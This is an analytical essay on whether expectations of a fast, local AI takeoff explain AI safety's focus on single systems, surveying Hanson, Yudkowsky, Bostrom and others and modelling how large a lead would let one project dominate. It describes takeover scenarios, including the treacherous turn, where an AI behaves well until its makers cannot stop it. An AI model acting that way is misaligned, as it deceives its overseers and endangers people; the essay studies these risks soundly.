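# Did the expectation of a fast, local takeoff cause AI safety's focus on single systems?

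## What is the single-system focus in AI safety, and what are the rival explanations of it?

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers want. Since the field took shape around 2000, researchers have usually studied a single powerful system, and this habit is the single-system focus. They imagine or build one AI, ask what goals it has, and ask what would happen if those goals differed from the ones its makers intended.

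Two recent reports describe the focus on single systems as the norm. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, write that most AI safety work deals with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system (interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model). Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, reach the same conclusion by reviewing the standard methods, each of which deals with one model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human judgement with a written list of principles. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out while working towards an answer.

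Much of the early writing came from two institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2024.

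Critics often attribute AI safety's focus on single systems to utility theory, the mathematics of rational choice, which they say led researchers to picture an AI as a lone agent with a fixed goal. A rival explanation is that researchers expected one project to improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, after which no other system would matter much. The phrase "single-system focus" covers several things, so it helps to clarify what these explanations are meant to explain before comparing them.

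### A method, a forecast and a blind spot

In its mildest meaning, the single-system focus is a method of studying one AI at a time, with no view on how many others there are. A stronger meaning is a forecast that one AI will come to dominate the world. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, and he calls a lead large enough to produce one a decisive strategic advantage. Some critics use the phrase to mean too little attention to the incentives among many actors, such as firms racing each other to release a product or states that fear falling behind. Harm from these incentives, usually called structural risk, may occur without a faulty system or a malicious user.

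A person can have one of these without the others. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the single-system method, considering only how to make AI behave as one designer, or one set of designers, intends. But he worries that humans will permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many", and doesn't forecast that a single system will dominate. He also discusses incentives at some length, including how developers in a race might cut back on safety to keep their place.

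Safety work can also involve several AIs without having anything to do with rivalry between firms or states. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of proposals for safer AI use several AIs at once, for instance two models debating in front of a judge. Such a scheme can run entirely inside one laboratory. Aligning every system with its owner would not remove the rivalry, because two perfectly obedient military AIs could still fight each other if their governments were hostile.

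AI safety neglects risks from interacting AIs less than it used to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, has a separate category for these risks, including conflict and collusion that arise from incentives.

Causal claims look easier to establish than they are when the meaning of "single-system focus" shifts from methods to forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues make this shift when they write that the field's focus on individual systems rests on the assumption that a monolithic artificial general intelligence will eventually emerge. They may be right about the history, but the methods alone don't imply that forecast. A laboratory can apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to whatever model it has just built without believing anything about how many rivals that model will face.

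### Takeoff: speed, continuity and locality

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea owes a lot to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would therefore also beat them at designing machines. Each machine could then build a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Researchers speak of recursive self-improvement when an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. This process may not run away, since, as Carlsmith notes, feedback loops can also die out.

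People who argue about takeoff are often arguing about different properties of it. Barnett (2020) collected more than half a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* to sort out the confusion, and a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA separates speed, continuity and polarity (how concentrated power is among AI systems).

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Bostrom used slightly different categories, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

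In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems precede each powerful one, and progress roughly follows the path people would have expected from earlier progress. The researcher Katja Grace, whose definition Barnett adapts, measures jumps from that path in years. An advance counts as a ten-year discontinuity if it would have taken ten years at the old rate of progress. A continuous takeoff can still be fast if the earlier trend was already steep.

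In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined, whereas in a distributed takeoff many projects share the growth. "Foom" is slang for a takeoff that is both fast and local. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the likelihood of foom on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Even *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's written case for foom, has a separate section titled "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions".

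Hanson's own forecast is an example of a fast but distributed takeoff. He argued that software copies of human brains could make world output double within months without any project or small group of projects pulling far ahead of everyone else.

For one that is slow but local, take a mechanism from Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*. Suppose that AI progress is smooth and that the best algorithms never go on sale. The leading project keeps its discoveries, puts its output back into its own research, and draws further ahead of competitors who cannot buy what they lack. At some point it can overpower them all. Hoffman's mechanism has no fixed timetable, and a lead that compounded over twenty years would do. (He also gives reasons why it might fail. Secrets leak, and the leader may earn most by renting out its AI, which hands rivals much of the benefit.)

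The three properties are logically independent but surely related in practice. A three-month lead could be decisive if takeoff lasts two weeks, but would matter little if it lasts thirty years. So someone who expects a fast takeoff has some reason to expect a local one too, and the early writers often expected both.

Finally, the word "slow" can mislead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so a "slow" takeoff by this definition would bring the fastest growth in economic history. One forum post on the subject is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

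### Utility functions and maximizers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where *a* is the action and *o* runs over the outcomes. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. If an AI's utility is the number of paperclips in existence, ten clips for certain scores 10, while a coin toss between thirty clips and none scores 15, so the AI takes the coin toss. The maximizer framing models advanced AI as such an agent, with a fixed utility function. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs an influential argument for this framing. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and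 C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. Agents that maximize expected utility avoid such traps, the argument goes, and a very capable AI would presumably avoid them too. On this view, the AI would behave *as if* it were maximizing a utility function, whether or not its code contained one.

### The two explanations as causal claims

According to the utility-theory explanation, the maximizer framing caused the single-system focus. Much of the material for this view comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at FHI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled that nobody used to know what advanced AI would look like, so people started from the intelligent actors they did know, themselves, and abstracted until they had a rational, utility-directed agent. In his 2019 report of the same name, he added that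 this abstraction began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Elsewhere he describes the rational superintelligent agent with narrow goals as a long-established reference problem of AI safety.

That starting point leads easily to a focus on single systems, because the theory has one agent facing an environment that includes everyone else, human or machine. The obvious question is then what the agent's utility function contains. Groups are harder to handle. In a section of his report quoted in the forum discussion *Drexler on AI Risk*, Drexler points out that there is no canonical way to aggregate the utilities of several agents, and that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. Read as a causal claim, the explanation implies that if researchers had modelled AI as, say, a collection of services, they would have turned to populations and institutions much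 sooner, whatever they thought about takeoff.

The single-system focus is certainly associated with a preference-based approach to alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach's common assumptions, including that expected utility is the standard for designing and analysing AI, and that an AI aligned to one person maximizes the satisfaction of that person's preferences. But the approach also includes a rule for aligning AI to many people, by aggregating their preferences. So it can accommodate more than one human, though it's less obvious that it can accommodate more than one AI.

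According to the takeoff explanation, researchers studied single systems because they expected a fast, local takeoff. Hanson argued for a version of it in 2017. If one AI will become stronger than everyone else combined, its goals will determine the future, and laws, bargains and competition among the rest will stop mattering. Hoffman also ties research priorities to the forecast. If a single AI will rule, giving it values compatible with human survival may be the only problem worth solving; if many will share power, building institutions that keep them cooperating may matter more. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on AI governance at FHI, later drew a similar contrast for his own field. The takeoff explanation implies that the same people, with the same utility theory, would have worked on institutions and incentives if they had expected distributed growth.

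Both are claims about history. A forecast can be wrong, and the research it prompted can still turn out to be what was needed.

### What the takeoff explanation predicts

If the takeoff explanation is right, four things should be true.

1. Early texts cite takeoff as their reason. The people who chose to study one system should have said, at the time, that they did so because they expected one system to pull ahead. Authors do rationalize, so the most telling passages are those that say what the author would work on if growth were slow or distributed.

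2. The maximizer framing can be held without the single-system focus. There is some support for this already. Hoffman assumes from the outset that advanced AIs will behave as though they have utility functions, and still treats a stable world of many AIs as a live possibility with safety priorities of its own. Economists, for that matter, fill whole markets with maximizers. This shows that the framing is not enough to produce the focus. It leaves open that the framing gave a push.

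3. Priorities move when takeoff views move. If opinion shifts towards gradual, distributed growth, work on competition and structural risk should increase afterwards, and increase most among those who changed their minds. Matching dates alone would be weak evidence, because a young field gains new people, new money and new technology all at once.

4. People who reject fast, local takeoff drop the focus. This looks like the hardest test to pass, since it applies person by person. Carlsmith is an awkward case from the start: he declines to assume that takeoff will be fast, discontinuous or concentrated, and his subject is still how to align AI with its designers. One author proves little, but the explanation would be in trouble if he were typical.

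The focus could also have had both causes. Researchers may have chosen to study single systems because of the forecast, and used utility theory because it supplied the tools. If so, early texts should contain both kinds of reason, and a change of mind about takeoff should change only some of the research.

Belief in a local takeoff and the single-system focus could also have a common cause, which would be harder to spot. Suppose people began by picturing intelligence as a quantity held within a single mind. They would find it easy to imagine one machine racing ahead, and natural to study one machine. The same people would then hold the belief and have the focus, though neither caused the other, and persuading them to give up the belief would not change their research.

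Another possible explanation is that single systems are easier to study. Hammond and colleagues give two reasons for the neglect of multi-agent risks, neither of which involves takeoff or utility theory. They say that groups of advanced AIs were still rare at the time, and that aligning even one system was far from solved, with the multi-agent problem strictly more complex. A commenter on the forum post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers?* adds that the field has no good formal account of goal-directed systems weaker than expected utility maximization. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, complains that the field lacks good mathematics for agents composed of other agents. If this is the main cause, the focus should persist even if researchers change their minds about takeoff, and weaken only when groups of AIs become common or someone develops the mathematics to describe them.

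## Why would fast, local growth make one AI system the thing to worry about?

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, but in 2017 he gave one of the clearest accounts of why anyone who expects it should care so much about a single machine. He begins by noting that most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. One reason is that the people who build an organization want to keep control of it, because losing control wastes their investment and exposes them to lawsuits and retaliation.

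The other reason is that outsiders can restrain an organization that goes wrong. Its victims can sue it and its owners. People who dislike its conduct can boycott it and think better of others who do, and political coalitions can shut it out and turn governments against it. Outsiders can do all this without understanding the organization's motives or approving its actions in advance. Hanson saw no obvious reason why these restraints would fail once organizations ran on AI, so he thought outsiders could mostly leave internal controls to the owners.

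These restraints work only while the rest of the world is stronger than the rogue. A court needs someone able to enforce its judgment, and a boycott hurts only a firm that needs customers. Foom would remove that condition. In Hanson's version, a small team finds a large improvement to the architecture of its AI, and the improved AI helps the team find several more. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in that time. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task. Theft or innovation would be enough, since either would let it gather resources until it was stronger than everyone else combined.

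After a fast, local takeoff, nobody outside can restrain the system, so its behaviour depends on the design it started with. Expecting such a takeoff is therefore a reason to study one AI's goals. Those goals would matter to everyone, when otherwise they would concern only the owner and perhaps the owner's insurers. Hanson also concluded that anyone who thinks such a takeoff improbable should see much less value in working on AI risk now. He allowed one other motive for that work, a wish by people alive today to keep tight control over all later generations, but he doubted that this was worth attempting.

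### What a sudden lead adds

If a system gains a decisive strategic advantage suddenly, its makers lose the chance to learn by trial and error. Engineers usually find a design's flaws by watching early versions fail, and in a gradual takeoff they could practise on AIs that resembled the dangerous ones but were too weak to do lasting harm. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson restated Yudkowsky's argument that foom, once it begins, moves too fast for anyone to do much about it, so the only chance to act is beforehand. Yudkowsky's argument, as Hanson restated it, was also that people have to start early because nobody can predict when foom will begin.

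Hanson called this a plausible argument for anyone who accepted the scenario, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose human-level AI arrives in a single jump, at an unknown time, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance that it arrives next year is then about half a percent, which he agreed is high enough to justify doing something. If AI instead comes through a long series of small steps, it will take roughly as long as people expect, perhaps ten percent more or less, and they will have warning before it arrives.

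A sudden lead also makes deception more dangerous. An AI whose goals differ from its makers' has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It can act on its real goals once they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, and it means good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. A treacherous turn could also happen in a slow takeoff, but a fast one leaves people less time to notice that something is wrong, and a local one leaves no other system strong enough to respond.

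Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, researchers at FHI, compared this with a slower path. They reasoned that if companies develop advanced AI commercially, the companies will probably license copies to many users, and competitors will have time to catch up. A treacherous turn, or any single flaw in one AI, would then matter less. They didn't claim that a world of many AIs would be better overall. The point about licences seems weaker than the one about competitors, because other AIs protect people only if they don't share the flaw. A thousand copies of one model share its flaws, and might turn on their users for the same reason at the same moment.

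### How large a lead would have to be

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a faster takeoff makes the leading project more likely to win outright. A toy model illustrates why. Suppose the power of an AI project is a single number that doubles every *d* days, and that all projects follow the same path from different starting dates. A project that is *L* days ahead of another is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as powerful.

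If AI projects doubled in power every twenty years, roughly as world output does, a project with a six-month lead would be less than 2% more powerful than the next one. If they doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as powerful.

Even that may not be enough to dominate. If one project is ahead of 999 equally powerful rivals, it must be more than 999 times as powerful as each of them to outweigh them combined, which takes about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024). A six-month lead allows ten doublings only if *d* is under about 18 days. With a one-month doubling time, the leader would be 64 times as powerful as any single rival but would have only about 6% of their combined power.

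With *N* projects, the condition is *L* > *d* × log₂(*N* − 1). The required lead therefore grows slowly with the number of projects. Ten projects require a lead of 3.2 doublings, and a million require 20.

So far *d* has been constant. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential, and a fixed lead in time makes the leader increasingly powerful relative to a rival. For example, if power is proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the time left until the formula reaches infinity, the leader is 1 + *L*/*s* times as powerful as the rival. With a six-month lead, that factor is 1.1 when five years remain, 2 when six months remain, and 7 when one month remains. It passes 999 only in the last four hours or so. Real growth would run into physical limits before then, so the example shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

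Copying makes it harder for one project to pull far ahead. If rivals can reproduce every advance within three months, by reading papers, hiring staff or stealing files, no project can stay more than three months ahead. To outweigh 999 others, a project would then have to double every nine days instead of every 18.

The model may overstate the power a leading project would need, since rivals rarely unite and the project could defeat them one at a time. But it may also understate that power, because the leader would have to reckon with governments and armies as well as other AI projects.

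### How large leads were in 2026

By public measures, no developer has recently stayed far ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than fifty tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days from March 2023. Between the end of its lead and June 2026, seventeen models ranked first, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

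Those figures count models, so the lead can change when a company's new model passes its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI led for over six months before a Google model passed it. The count also treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, is a more useful figure for copying. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also at Epoch AI, estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. They counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

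The gap in scores was eight points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Putting these leads into the toy model gives the longest doubling time at which each would be decisive:

| Lead | Among 10 equal projects | Among 1,000 equal projects |
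|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 15 days | 5 days |
| Four months | 38 days | 12 days |
| Six months | 58 days | 18 days |

An 18-day doubling time multiplies power about a millionfold in a year, which is hard to take seriously as a near-term forecast. A 58-day doubling time multiplies it about eightyfold, which is still extraordinary but much less absurd. The forecast's plausibility therefore depends heavily on how many projects count as real contenders. We can't tell from the index which row or column is closest to the truth about power, because a point on it measures test performance, not the ability to win a conflict.

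Public scores also might not show the lead that matters most. Edwards and Emberson note that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. A project that was pulling ahead by using its AI for its own research would have good reason not to release it.

Whether such a project could pull ahead depends partly on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, and AI has had such loops for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which AI can speed up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing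 power. They use simple economic models to derive the condition for it in terms of elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. Some writers have assumed that automating all AI research would be enough, which Cunningham and colleagues consider a confusion.

Two of the co-authors introduce the work in a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They explain that they wanted to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. Acceleration would shrink *d* in the toy model, but it wouldn't by itself make takeoff local, because several laboratories could accelerate together.

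Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, would not regard the 2026 figures as evidence against foom. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he defended the idea of a sudden takeoff in one small project. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than today's language models, built on learning algorithms like those of the human brain, which he thinks are fairly simple and could run on modest hardware. Once somebody finds those algorithms, going from unimpressive to superhuman could take very little further research. If he is right, the race between language models is almost no guide to how far ahead the first project to build this other kind of AI would be.

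A large laboratory could copy a recipe simple enough for a small team to find, but only if it had time, and Byrnes argues that it might not. In terms of the model, he expects *d* to be so short that even a modest *L* is enough.

Byrnes's disagreement with Hanson is about how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big advances. Hanson told AI Impacts that most innovation consists of many small improvements. He noted that the most cited papers in a field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives got better mostly by small steps. He granted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go, was a big advance, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He said his view would shift if he saw examples of a single big innovation transforming a system's performance, and in particular evidence that human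 brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their architecture. He read the research as showing that several modest changes had been enough. Byrnes could still be right if that reading is correct, because his argument requires only that there be a simple recipe AI researchers haven't found yet, however evolution arrived at it.

### Could a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

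The forecaster Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, challenged the view that gradual growth rules out a dominant project. He granted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, but still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more.

His evidence came from military history. He argued that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it stood thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a lead of four months to three years should be decisive when everything moves ten to a hundred times faster, and leads of that length are common in technology.

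Critics answered that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that a project could get ahead of all its rivals while producing only a small part of the world's new ideas, because it could use its own secret discoveries as well as everyone's published ones. Secrets can also last long enough to matter. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The project wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, either, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company covered the losses.

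Christiano objected that hoarding would make a project fall behind those that traded. Companies gain access to each other's private innovations through trade, and they need chips, energy and other physical capital that only the wider economy can supply. He accepted that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war, and Kokotajlo suggested that a government might do this by taxing a booming AI economy and spending the money on a secret project of its own.

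A few months later Kokotajlo realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake his critics had missed. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart and speed up, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both, the leading car may gain a little distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks quickly. Similarly, if most new ideas are public, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up is nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

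He still thought that a lead of a few months to a few years would be decisive if it lasted, but he withdrew his argument that it probably would last. The correction also exposes an assumption in the toy model, that *L* stays fixed while *d* shrinks. That is reasonable if the leader's own AI produces the speed-up. If the speed-up comes from tools that everybody can buy, *L* shrinks along with *d*, the leader stays the same number of doublings ahead, and faster growth gives it no extra advantage. Forecasts of a local takeoff therefore depend more on how much of the improvement stays inside one project than on how fast AI improves.

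### Is there a reason to hurry without foom?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, thought Hanson had missed several reasons for urgency. His reply, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in August 2017 and posted later, gives four, none of which needs one AI to outgrow the rest:

- Property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between humans and AIs, even if the AIs are many and evenly matched.
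- Alignment is an extra demand on a design, and probably an expensive one. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs could take over the economy at a pace that is slow by their standards but fast by ours, which would leave little time to solve alignment before human values counted for almost nothing.
- Very capable AIs could manipulate what people believe and want. A person might need an equally capable, aligned AI for protection.

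All four are reasons to work on alignment, and the last is a reason to build a single trustworthy system in a world full of others. So foom would give everyone a reason to care how one AI is designed, as Hanson argues, but some reasons to care would remain without it.

Hanson's answer was mostly about timing. He agreed that a few people should keep watch on the problem. But he said that solving a problem depends mainly on the total resources spent on it, and that if society waits for warning signs, it will have more money and know more about the systems. He told AI Impacts that building a field too early would be like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

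Dai replied that the field was not short of money. Funders can save money for later, but a researcher who stays out of alignment now doesn't add to the number available later. He also thought the safest approaches to alignment depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more even if work started immediately. Another commenter said that adding researchers would not speed up the work proportionally, just as fifty Einsteins would not have developed general relativity fifty times as fast.

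Much of this disagreement was about when human-level AI would arrive. Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and he offered to bet against Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. His advice to wait depends heavily on his longer timescale, which looks much harder to defend in 2026 than his doubts that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.

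Dai also asked Hanson whose reasons he was describing, and how foom could be the main reason for concern when Christiano, for one, thought foom unlikely and alignment urgent. Hanson replied that he meant the best argument for concern and wasn't trying to classify people's motives, although he had run a Twitter poll about those motives. On that reading, his 2017 argument is about what a belief in foom would justify. We would have to look at what researchers wrote at the time to tell whether the belief actually led them to study single systems.

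## What reasons did the early strategy writings give for studying one system?

Most of the well-known writing on AI strategy between 1965 and 2014 is about a single AI. In nine of the texts that shaped the field, the most common reason for this focus is that a self-improving AI would far surpass everything else. Only one uses utility theory as a reason to expect one dominant AI, and it also relies on takeoff. But some authors give no reason, and others give reasons that would apply at any takeoff speed.

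### One machine, because machines improve machines

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concentrated on the machine that would start an intelligence explosion because he thought people would never need to invent another, provided that this one was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

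Good said little more than that about safety. He spent about four pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the rest of the paper on recall, meaning and the groups of brain cells that might store it. He also didn't argue that there would be only one machine. The intelligence explosion he described would still happen if ten laboratories each had machines designing better machines.

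The journalist James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good returned to the paper in autobiographical notes from 1998. The paper had opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. His later view is harder to classify because this risk is structural but still compatible with the idea of an intelligence explosion.

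Alan Turing also expected a quick transition, but he imagined many machines rather than one. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed MIRI from 2011 to 2015, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk (*AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The quotation omits a sentence in which Turing imagined the machines conversing with each other to sharpen their wits.

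In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) expected fast improvement to lead to a single AI "because of the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement". The work is a design for "Friendly AI", his term for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. In his default scenario, one "seed" AI, a program designed for self-improvement, becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as fast as physical materials allow. This gives it, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

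This is direct evidence for the takeoff explanation, from the year after the Singularity Institute began. Yudkowsky also wrote that he pictured an ultrarapid takeoff because he thought it was the most likely outcome. But he mentioned two other reasons that don't depend on how likely it was.

One reason was the size of the stakes. A few million lives depend on an AI that runs a city's traffic, while billions would depend on one far beyond human ability. He reckoned that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the superhuman AI should count as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. He didn't consider himself bound by the arithmetic, but he thought it was a valid consideration in choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

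The other reason was engineering caution. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's revenue will assume half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer will assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster might expect AIs to work within the world economy, where they would need human cooperation whatever their goals. A cautious designer should assume that an AI has its own nanotechnology and that "game-theoretical considerations cannot be assumed to apply", so the designer can't rely on trade or the threat of retaliation to restrain it. Hanson argued in 2017 that this follows from foom, but Yudkowsky could use it as a safety margin even if foom was improbable.

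### What Yudkowsky would have done about many AIs

His method had the awkward consequence of putting a "monolithic, singleton AI" on his list of assumptions that a cautious designer should *not* make. Such a designer should plan for many AIs with different goals, which might form a society or evolve. The designer should also assume that one unfriendly AI among millions could severely harm humanity, and shouldn't count on the majority to stop it.

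In 2001, Yudkowsky considered a world of many AIs and proposed holding each one to a higher standard, rather than relying on institutions to keep them cooperating. He thought that proposals to evolve diverse populations of AIs would make Friendliness substantially more difficult. He would apparently have been interested in the design of each AI even if he hadn't expected a fast, local takeoff, which counts against the takeoff explanation in his case.

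A defender of that explanation could reply that this argument still assumes self-improvement, since one AI in a million endangers everyone only if it can become very powerful by itself. That seems right, but the belief behind the focus is then broader than a belief in local takeoff, because it is enough to think that a single AI could do enormous harm, whether or not it outgrows the rest of the world.

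Yudkowsky introduces goals when he explains how an AI chooses. The AI predicts where each option leads, gives each a numerical desirability, and takes the option with the highest number. This looks a lot like the maximizer framing, but he uses it to describe the choices of one mind and draws no conclusion from it about how many minds there would be.

### Taking one AI for granted

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superior planning and the technologies it could develop would make the first superintelligence very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled. He thought it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. Earlier in the paper, he wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, but he didn't connect the two points.

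Bostrom needed to explain why the first superintelligence would be ahead of a second one. Better planning and technology would put it ahead of people, but not ahead of another superintelligence finished a month later. A transition lasting days would explain it, since the first AI could act before the other existed. A reader can easily supply this step, and Bostrom may have thought it too obvious to write down.

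He also noted that artificial minds might quickly become numerous, because copying a program costs almost nothing once the hardware exists. But he suggested that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into one "super-intellect". This reason to expect a single system applies however fast AI arrives.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave no argument for one AI. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and should act where those wishes agree. The proposal involves billions of people but only one AI, so conflicts between people become a problem of combining their wishes inside that AI.

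There are signs that expectations about takeoff lay behind this. Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to finish before somebody else threw together an AI that "only does recursive self-improvement". When readers asked where such an AI would get so much power, he answered with a joke about gods and links to an introduction to the Singularity and to his theory of general intelligence. He treated the question as already answered elsewhere, so the 2004 text may omit the reason because he thought he had settled the matter in 2001.

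The essay does use the phrase "expected utility maximizer". Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying maximizer with a fixed utility function would not let anyone change that function, so its makers could not correct a mistake. He worried about repairing one AI's goals. He also noted that human psychology isn't based on utility functions and that choosing the formalism already introduces some error.

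He also aimed to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules. He hoped that if the AI served everyone, factions would have less to gain by building their own. This treats rivalry between projects, a structural risk, as something that the design of a single system can reduce. He thought only a handful of projects might accidentally build dangerous AI. He worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning university and company researchers, who were much more likely to build it first.

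Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to this at the time. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he complained that Yudkowsky discounted the politics that would come before the singularity, as Yudkowsky had in earlier guidelines. The criticism that single-system work neglects politics is therefore more than twenty years old, and the people it was aimed at expected a fast takeoff.

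By 2012 the unit of study was less clearly a single system. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" to systems, in the plural, far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. They pointed out that someone could copy a human-level AI many times, and called a set of copies with shared goals a "copy clan". A clan would avoid many of the coordination problems that slow groups of people.

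Muehlhauser and Salamon treated many AI systems as one because the systems shared a goal. For safety purposes, a clan of systems with one goal is close to being one agent, however many computers it runs on. Takeoff was their reason for urgency, since they wanted people to prepare for a controlled intelligence explosion before an uncontrolled one could begin.

### A singleton with many minds

In a mailing-list message of November 1998, Bostrom explained that a "singleton" could contain many independent minds, such as human ones, and "does not imply a unity of mind." The word therefore doesn't mean a lone AI, despite how it sounds. The idea had more to do with global efficiency. Bostrom contrasted it with a scenario of Hanson's in which colonists race each other into space and burn up resources they could have shared.

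*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) also gives coordination as the reason. A world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve some basic coordination problems, and a good singleton would solve them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies.

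This argument does not depend on a takeoff or on utility theory. A world government that took five centuries to form would count as the single authority Bostrom describes. He was motivated by concern about destructive competition, which critics accuse the single-system tradition of ignoring, and he concluded that the world might need one authority to end it.

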